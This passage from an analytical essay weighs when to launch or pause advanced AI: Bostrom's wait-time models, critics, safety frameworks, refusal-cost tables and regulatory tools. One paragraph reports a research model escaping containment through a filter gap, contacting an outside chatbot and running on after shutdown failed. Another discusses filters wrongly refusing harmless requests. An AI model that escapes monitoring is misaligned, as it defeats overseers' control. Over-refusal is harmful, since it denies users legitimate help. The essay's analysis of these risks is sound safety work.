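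With an m₀ of 0.75 percent and an r of 0.1, the threshold falls from 19 to 6.3 percent, and the best wait starting from a 50 percent risk rises from about nine and a half years to almost 21. People alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait is between these two figures. At an r of 0.01, the threshold falls from 69 to 39 percent, so launching immediately at a 50 percent risk is no longer best.

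The right launch date also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old with eight years left has a yearly death rate of about 12.5 percent. If r is 0.1, that person should want to launch at any risk below 55 percent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes after a launch, so another year of delay barely lowers that person's life expectancy. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch. He adds that a policy that prioritizes the worst off would therefore shorten the pause.

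### Discounting and better lives

The basic model counts a year of life 1,000 years from now as much as next year. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, and the ordinary 40 about 18. If safety research achieves nothing, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97 to 44 percent.

He then lets life after a successful launch be better as well as longer, and finally lets each extra year matter less to people who already expect many. The last four rows of this table all use the 3 percent discount rate:

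| Assumption | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 0 |
| Future years discounted | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life also twice as good | 0 | 6.7 years | 0 |
| Life also ten times as good | 0 | 4.1 years | 0 |
| Life twice as good, extra years matter less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

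Discounting shrinks the distant benefits of a launch, so people have less reason to hurry. A better life after the launch gives them more reason to hurry, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people who faced a 50 percent risk that fell by 10 percent a year should still wait about three and a half years, because waiting raises their chance of getting it.

The results are most sensitive to assumptions when progress is slow. At 1 percent progress a year, discounting alone changes the advice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years, and assuming life is twice as good changes it back to launching immediately.

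### A short pause near the end

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in research once researchers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50 percent and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent.

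Progress in the scenario slows at exactly these points. The pause should therefore end when research stops producing much, as Carlsmith's comparison also implies. The risk may still be alarming then. After 1.3 years, a risk that started at 50 percent would still be about 26 percent.

Bostrom advises developers to reach the necessary capability quickly and then be ready to pause before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, they should speed up at the start so that the burst of safety progress comes sooner. His advice conflicts with proposals to stop development now. It depends on the burst actually happening and on developers being willing to stop at the most profitable moment.

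If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, the best plan is a rule that sets the launch date based on the results, rather than a date fixed in advance. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk, because developers launch sooner when the tests go well.

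Medical progress would favor a longer pause. If death rates fell to 1 in 1,400 a year just as superintelligence became possible, the best pause in the first scenario would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a starting risk of 50 percent.

Bostrom also worries that a pause might never end. The people in charge may usually be neither old nor sick, so they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then others in the same position will have replaced them. A pause by the leading company alone would avoid this problem because it would end when a competitor caught up, but it would end then regardless of how safe the system was.

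### Average lifespans and consent

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A commenter on the forum version pointed out that killing 97 percent of people for certain and giving the remaining 3 percent 1,400 years each would then pass the same test as a 97 percent risk of killing everyone. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would accept the trade.

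The commenter added that people who care even slightly about future generations should prefer the certain killing to the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants. The same comparison applies to the models with a pause, where launching at a 19 percent risk is equivalent, in years of life, to killing about 1.5 billion people so that the rest can live much longer.

Bostrom replied that the now-or-never comparison shows what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He also suggested that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. These are good distinctions, but the model includes none of them, so a higher life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

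The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom's analysis replaces what people want with a calculation of their well-being. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. That is a guess, but Bostrom's allowance for caution looks weak. In the version where extra years matter less, someone would still accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling the discounted value of their remaining life. Bostrom takes this degree of caution from studies of how people value length of life. But he also writes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and it is hard to believe that many would accept a 40 percent chance of death.

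Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom gave a partial answer on the forum when the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit raised a similar point. Bostrom said that a patient decides whether to have surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't address the case where a company launches without asking anyone.

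Bostrom says early in the paper that he will consider only existing people and leave future generations for later work. Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause", because Bostrom could disown reckless conclusions by saying he only calculated where that perspective leads. Bostrom repeats the limitation in his conclusions and adds that his analysis does not imply support for any particular policy. But Kulveit expected people to quote the paper loosely as a case for speeding up, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

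### Counting future generations

Another commenter, habryka, suggested that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they might have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and people today might never have existed. Bostrom answered that he was examining one moral view, not endorsing it as the whole truth. He also argued that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. But a government can give future people much less weight than living ones and still care a lot about extinction.

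Bostrom argued in 2003 that if all future people count, even very long delays can be best when they lower existential risk. If civilization could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would give up only one hundred-millionth of that future, so even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would justify it. The main danger of waiting is then that something else destroys civilization first.

Bostrom credits a simple rule for this case to a 2021 model by Binder: wait until the chance of a safe launch is growing no faster, in percentage terms, than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If h is that yearly risk, and the risk from AI falls at the rate r as before, the chance of a safe launch grows by rP/(1 − P) a year. The pause should end when this equals h, which happens when

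P = h/(r + h)

This is the earlier threshold with m₁ set to zero and h in place of m₀. With Carlsmith's figure of 0.1 percent a year for other catastrophes, and a starting risk of 50 percent, the two rules give these results:

| Rate of safety progress (r) | Counting years of life for people alive today | Maximizing civilization's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Launch now | Wait 170 years, until the risk is 9.1% |
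| 0.1 | Wait 9.5 years, until the risk is 19% | Wait 39 years, until the risk is 1.0% |
| 1 | Wait 3.0 years, until the risk is 2.4% | Wait 6.2 years, until the risk is 0.1% |

Valuing the future therefore makes the pause much longer, but not endless. If other catastrophes were ten times as likely, at 1 percent a year, the 39 years would fall to 17. The longest pauses also depend on research lowering the risk at the same rate for a century or more. If researchers ran out of ideas earlier, the pause should end earlier.

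The pause gets longer even if people give future generations only limited weight. The reader who found the misprint also calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for everyone who might come later. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. The same sacrifice lengthens every wait in Bostrom's basic table by at least four years.

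### If AI makes people richer but not longer-lived

Bostrom's willingness to accept large risks depends heavily on the prospect of longer lives. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), written before his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones considered a similar choice in which the main benefit was wealth. The figures below come from the 2023 working paper version.

In Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), society decides how many years to use a powerful AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. A year of life is worth v times a year's consumption, and v is now about 6 in the United States. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

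δ × v ≤ g

As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so v rises. Society should switch the AI off once v reaches g/δ, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Suppose the AI raises growth to 10 percent a year. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, society should use the AI until v reaches 10. If the risk is 2 percent, the limit is 5, and since v is already 6, society should never switch the AI on. The break-even risk, at which the limit equals today's v, is about 1.7 percent a year.

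How long it takes v to reach 10 depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra money. Jones measures this by a number for risk aversion:

| Risk aversion | Years of use at a 1% yearly risk | Final consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth would raise the value of a year of life by only a sixth, so it would justify a one-time extinction risk of at most about 14 percent. The limit is 97 percent in Bostrom's now-or-never comparison. Jones finds that much larger risks become acceptable if AI also lowers death rates, because years of life gained can be compared directly with years lost.

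Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, modeled a six-month pause that delays economic growth instead of cures. Without the pause, society switches on an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. He assumed the pause would lower that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause improved welfare only when people still valued extra wealth highly and either they discounted the future very little or the pause lowered the risk to 0.9 percent. In the best case it raised the value of the future by 3.27 percent. In the other cases it reduced welfare, but by much less.

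## How much safeguarding of AI systems is enough

AI companies decide for themselves how much protection each new model needs. The leading companies have published safety frameworks in which they say in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release, or even to continue training, without stronger safeguards.

### How a capability threshold works

Safeguards usually start when a model reaches a capability threshold, a specified ability linked to a severe scenario. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for weapons, for example, if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers choose abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. They typically test for these abilities during training,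 before release and after release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, reports that the policies it compared also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards aren't good enough.

The scenario behind the threshold describes how severe the harm would be, but often nobody states how likely it is. Developers can measure part of that likelihood. In one kind of test that the Forum describes, novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds.

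Suppose 100 groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 100,000 people, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is then about 0.1 percent. A model that doubles each group's chance adds about 0.1 percentage points, and one that multiplies it by ten adds about 0.9. But if only ten groups try, the second model adds about 0.09 points, roughly as much as the first did with 100 groups. So even a developer who knows exactly how much a model helps attackers can't say how dangerous it is to release without some idea of how many people would misuse it.

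### Protections for a model that might not need them

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, though it had not established that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, so the company "could not rule out" that the model had reached the threshold for requiring them. Under Anthropic's policy, a model gets the stronger protections unless the company has determined that it is sufficiently far below the threshold.

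This resembles the one percent doctrine in that a mere possibility brought the same protections as a certainty would have, but the burden is smaller. The new filters block only a narrow class of information, at first about biological weapons, and Anthropic expected them to add a moderate amount of computing. If such protections would be worth $1 billion for a model that had certainly reached the threshold, they would be worth $50 million for one with a 5 percent chance. Anthropic also wanted practice in running the protections before it clearly needed them, which is a good reason to start early whatever the likelihood.

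The company's standard was that its safeguards should be robust to persistent attempts at misuse, and it believed they were. It did not claim they were perfect, since outside testers had already found a few ways around the filters, which the company then fixed. This standard is more reasonable than demanding proof that misuse is impossible, but people could disagree about how many successful attempts a robust system may allow.

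Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. That condition concerns only the model's capabilities, so it would not cover a finding that attackers are rarer than expected, or that half the safeguards provide nearly all the protection. It is also getting harder to meet, because each generation of models is more capable, and Anthropic says that evaluating a model takes longer as it approaches a threshold. The forum post *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* supports releasing that later model under ASL-3 too, but warns that the company's process for such decisions is "breaking down".

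In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had taken a similar position and was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025). Assuming the worst about a model lets a company avoid a difficult measurement, but it is less useful for setting priorities because every new model soon gets the same label.

### A restricted release and then a general one

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because the model was so much better at hacking, the company gave it only to selected organizations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

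Temporarily restricting access works better against this kind of danger than against weapons. Defenders who get the model first can repair flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit, so each month of delay permanently removes some risk. The benefit should shrink as defenders fix the worst flaws and rival developers catch up, while everyone else keeps waiting for the model. A stopping rule would end the restriction when another month of repairs was worth less than another month of general use. To apply it, Anthropic would need to estimate how fast its partners were fixing serious flaws and how soon attackers would get a comparable model elsewhere. Both are easier to estimate than the chance of a catastrophe.

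With the later model's safeguards, someone whose harmless request triggers a false alarm still gets an answer, though a weaker one, so the company can set the alarm to go off more often.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026, for different reasons. The first time, it cited preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that level while it worked out further protections.

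Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion about its own models. It pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both companies may have been right, since their models and safeguards differed. Outsiders can't tell, because neither company had to show that its remaining risk was below an agreed figure. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports, so the threshold that led to the pause might change.

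The second pause, from September 20 to October 1, came after a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

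OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume them after validating its fixes and finishing more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. It would not resume work on the model that had escaped, and planned a new training run to replace it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) also quotes a vaguer condition, that training would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

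Engineers can check whether they have closed a particular gap, which is why this pause could end after 11 days. Learning how many other gaps remain is harder, and testing is a slow way to do it. If testers make 300 independent attempts to break out and all of them fail, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 1 percent. A company that ran 100,000 such jobs a year could still expect up to 1,000 escapes. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the testers would need about 300,000 failed attempts in a row. These results hold only if the tests resemble the models' real work.

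Earlier in the year, OpenAI gave a small group of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and saw unwanted behavior that its standard tests had missed. It withdrew access, built new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. Like the regulator's small trial of a new technology, a limited release like this one gives the company evidence while keeping the possible harm small.

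### Safety cases

A few days before the September pause ended, OpenAI proposed a more general condition in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any run of reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on their most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

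This improves on a list of safeguards because the developer has to explain how the evidence supports the conclusion, and critics can challenge a particular step in that reasoning. The burden of proof is on the developer, as under the British ALARP test.

Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, a definition that doesn't set the acceptable level. Aircraft designers aim for a set level, a chance of about 1 in a billion per flight hour that any one system fails catastrophically, and can support their estimates with long records of how parts fail. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation, partly because each advance in capability brings behavior nobody has seen before.

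In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company now runs its advanced training without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Anyone with access could test this 35-second limit, which September's failed shutdown would not have met. Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on how much damage a model could do in that time and how often it would try.

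### What refusals and monitoring cost

OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 percent of the computing power involved, according to The Next Web. If the yearly computing bill were $10 billion, the monitoring would cost $2 billion. If it halved the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would break even when the yearly likelihood of that catastrophe without monitoring was 0.4 percent.

Delays are another drawback of safeguarding. In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems told Beaumont, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, which makes a model more useful but also more likely to do things nobody authorized.

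Filters also refuse legitimate work. Anthropic calls such false alarms inevitable, though it says it greatly reduced them before Claude Opus 4's release. They matter because nearly everyone who asks a question about biology has a harmless reason. Imagine a billion conversations, of which 100 are serious attempts to get help with a weapon that could do $1,000 billion of damage. A wrongly refused request costs the user $5 in lost time:

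| Filter | Attempts stopped | Harmless requests refused | Cost of refusals | Cost per additional attempt stopped | Break-even chance that an attempt would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 95 | 1 million | $5 million | $53,000 | 1 in 19 million |
| Strict | 98 | 10 million | $50 million | $15 million | 1 in 67,000 |

The moderate filter is worth having even if each attempt is very unlikely to succeed, which supports Anthropic's decision to act before it was sure. The strict filter stops only three more attempts and refuses nine million more harmless requests. Those extra refusals are justified only if an attempt that gets past the moderate filter has more than a 1 in 67,000 chance of causing the disaster. A developer who considered only severity would have no reason to stop at either filter.

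A developer can also keep the same protection while wrongly refusing fewer requests. Anthropic lets organizations apply for exemptions from some of its filters. It checks that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules in the past, and it keeps monitoring them afterward. If half of the wrongly refused requests came from laboratories that could get an exemption, the strict filter's break-even chance would fall by half. But an exempt user could turn out to be the attacker, so the vetting needs to be good.

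### Limits that move

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a broader rule in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the proposal as requiring developers to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each threshold. Altman added that the limits could rise as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grew, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

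A limit that rises only after developers meet a condition can hold them back for a long time if the condition is demanding, and it avoids the main weakness of a legislated ban with no end date. Downes, who writes about education and technology, is therefore too harsh in calling such a limit a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". But Downes would be right if the companies decided for themselves when the safeguards were sufficient, because competition would always give them a reason to say yes.

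A shared limit needs a shared measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. (Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.) During the first stage of training, the model gives a probability to each word or part of a word that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, and

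perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 4 has the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is precise, and companies can compare it over time without agreeing on a set of exam questions.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, four days after Altman and Brockman's post, and published the company's own figures. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Companies could also game it. A limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, so a model could stay under the limit and still become much more dangerous.

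A better metric would fix those problems but still measure only ability. Suppose the companies agreed to stop at a perplexity of 3 until they had better monitoring. They would know exactly when to stop, but to know when to start again they would have to decide how good the monitoring must be, and that depends on how likely a model at that level is to cause a disaster despite it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has chosen delays of fixed length. Landymore reports that the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on what developers do. He is right about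 that, but it is no reason to leave out the likelihood, which the stopping rule already allows to fall as spending rises. A 14-day wait is worthwhile if people learn enough in that time to lower the risk, and the same test applies to waiting 28 days.

### Saying how much risk is tolerable

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in 2024 for stating the acceptable risk directly. A company might, for example, commit to adding no more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that criminals use its model to do a certain amount of damage. They thought such risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. So they recommended that companies first set a risk threshold, use it to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those for everyday decisions. They also thought regulators should eventually set the tolerable level of risk,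 since most of the people who bear the risk are not the company's customers or shareholders.

Under this compromise, if the company in the earlier example tolerates an increase of 0.1 percentage points a year and expects 100 groups to attempt an attack, it should add safeguards once a model doubles each group's chance of success. If it expects ten groups, it can wait until the model multiplies that chance by 11. The company would have to publish its estimate of the number of groups, and others could dispute it.

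Researchers have started to produce the numbers this requires. In 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that estimate how much AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. Multiplying the four estimates multiplies their errors. If each could be three times too high or too low, the product could be up to 81 times too high or too low, although the errors would probably not all go in the same direction.

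The Forecasting Research Institute took a simpler approach the same year and asked 46 biosecurity experts for the yearly likelihood of an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000. The last column below counts exactly 100,000 deaths in each epidemic:

| Situation | Median estimate | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 0.3% | 300 |
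| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 400 |

At $10 million a life, these safeguards would be worth buying if they cost less than $11 billion a year. They would leave only 0.1 percentage points of the extra risk. Removing that too would be worth $1 billion a year, which is the most that a government that accepted the estimates would have reason to pay for still stronger protection against this particular threat.

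It should not accept them too readily. They are medians of expert opinion about an event with few precedents, and most of the experts expected AI to reach the level in the second row only after 2030. Tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. People who misjudged the speed of progress by at least five years may have misjudged the percentages too. If the true reduction in risk were a tenth as large, the safeguards would be worth $1.1 billion a year, and if a typical epidemic of this kind killed 10 million people, they would be worth $1,100 billion. Further research can narrow each of these uncertainties separately.

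The European Union has so far let companies choose the tolerable level of risk. Companies that sign its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI must describe and justify how they decide whether a serious risk is acceptable. They normally use tiers based on what a model can do, add a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses such risks for the EU and for California, which has its own law on catastrophic AI risks.

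The code therefore requires companies to have a criterion, which many safety promises do not. But it sets no numerical limit like the British ones on tolerable risks to workers and the public, so two companies could follow it faithfully and accept likelihoods of harm that differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Maximin in the law of AI

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) responds to an argument in the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Matthew Tokson, a law professor, replies that governments have often acted on risks they could not quantify, such as pandemics and climate change. He thinks regulators can follow maximin when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe.

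Tokson's case is stronger than the maximin rule he bases it on. Strict maximin gives no reason to support California's proposed SB 1047, as he does, because the bill's basic safety requirements would only have made a catastrophe less likely. (The governor vetoed it later that month.) Tokson also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if its uncertain costs outweighed its uncertain benefits, which is a cost-benefit test.

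Jones relies on likelihood throughout. He says that most AI experts in one survey put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more, but the survey supports that only for some questions. He also explains how to estimate this risk by multiplying the chance that researchers develop AI more capable than people, the chance that its goals conflict with human ones, and the chance that it then wipes people out. He suggests judging each chance from history, including the extinctions that humans and invasive species have caused.

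Someone who multiplies chances of 50, 40 and 50 percent gets 10 percent. A skeptic who halved each chance would get 1.25 percent. The two could then discuss which precedents are relevant, though the history of invasive species may be of little use for judging software that people design and can test. Either figure would justify modest safety requirements, but they might disagree about expensive ones.

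AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that when regulators adopt the precautionary principle, it can distort priorities and stifle innovation, and that the EU's rules were originally based on an older kind of AI. It recommends regulating specific applications instead. That makes sense for a medical chatbot or a hiring tool, because regulators can see what the system is for. It helps less with a general model that might assist an attacker, because nobody sells the attacker's use as an application.

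### Circular A-4

Circular A-4, the White House's instructions for analyzing proposed regulations, partly determines whether US agencies use precaution or cost-benefit analysis. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, proposed amending it to cover catastrophic and existential risks. Agencies would apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to these risks, and would also follow separate principles against ignoring a risk just because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold.

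He rejects the precautionary principle as unjustified in theory and indeterminate in practice. He argues mainly against Knightian uncertainty, which he rejects for the same reason as Friedman. He also discusses the Dutch book argument, which holds that anyone whose bets don't fit a consistent set of probabilities can be made to lose money. For example, someone who pays $60 for a ticket worth $100 if AI causes a disaster this century, and $60 for one worth $100 if it doesn't, will lose $20 whatever happens.

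He acknowledges that people can refuse strange bets, but a regulator has to decide, because allowing a technology is also a decision. This is a good answer to officials who treat an unknown risk as zero. But it doesn't give them better grounds for the probability they act on, which was Sunstein's reply to Friedman.

Phillips-Robins seems to recognize the difficulty, because he doesn't want agencies to rely on the numbers alone. When a result depends on a tiny, uncertain probability of an enormous loss, he wants them to explain it carefully in words as well. Weitzman asked something similar of economists. An agency that proposed strict AI safeguards would then have to say why it believed the scenario, how much the safeguards would help, and what people would lose.

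The circular has changed twice since then. The Biden administration revised it in November 2023, setting a standard discount rate of 2 percent. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which uses rates of 3 and 7 percent. Higher rates lower the estimated value of protection against distant catastrophes. A benefit of $1 billion in 30 years is worth $552 million today at 2 percent, $412 million at 3 percent and $131 million at 7 percent.

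The 2003 version allows break-even analysis when an agency can't quantify an important benefit. If a rule on AI safeguards cost $2 billion a year and guarded against a $1 trillion catastrophe in the near future, the agency would have to argue that the rule lowered the catastrophe's yearly likelihood by at least 0.2 percentage points.
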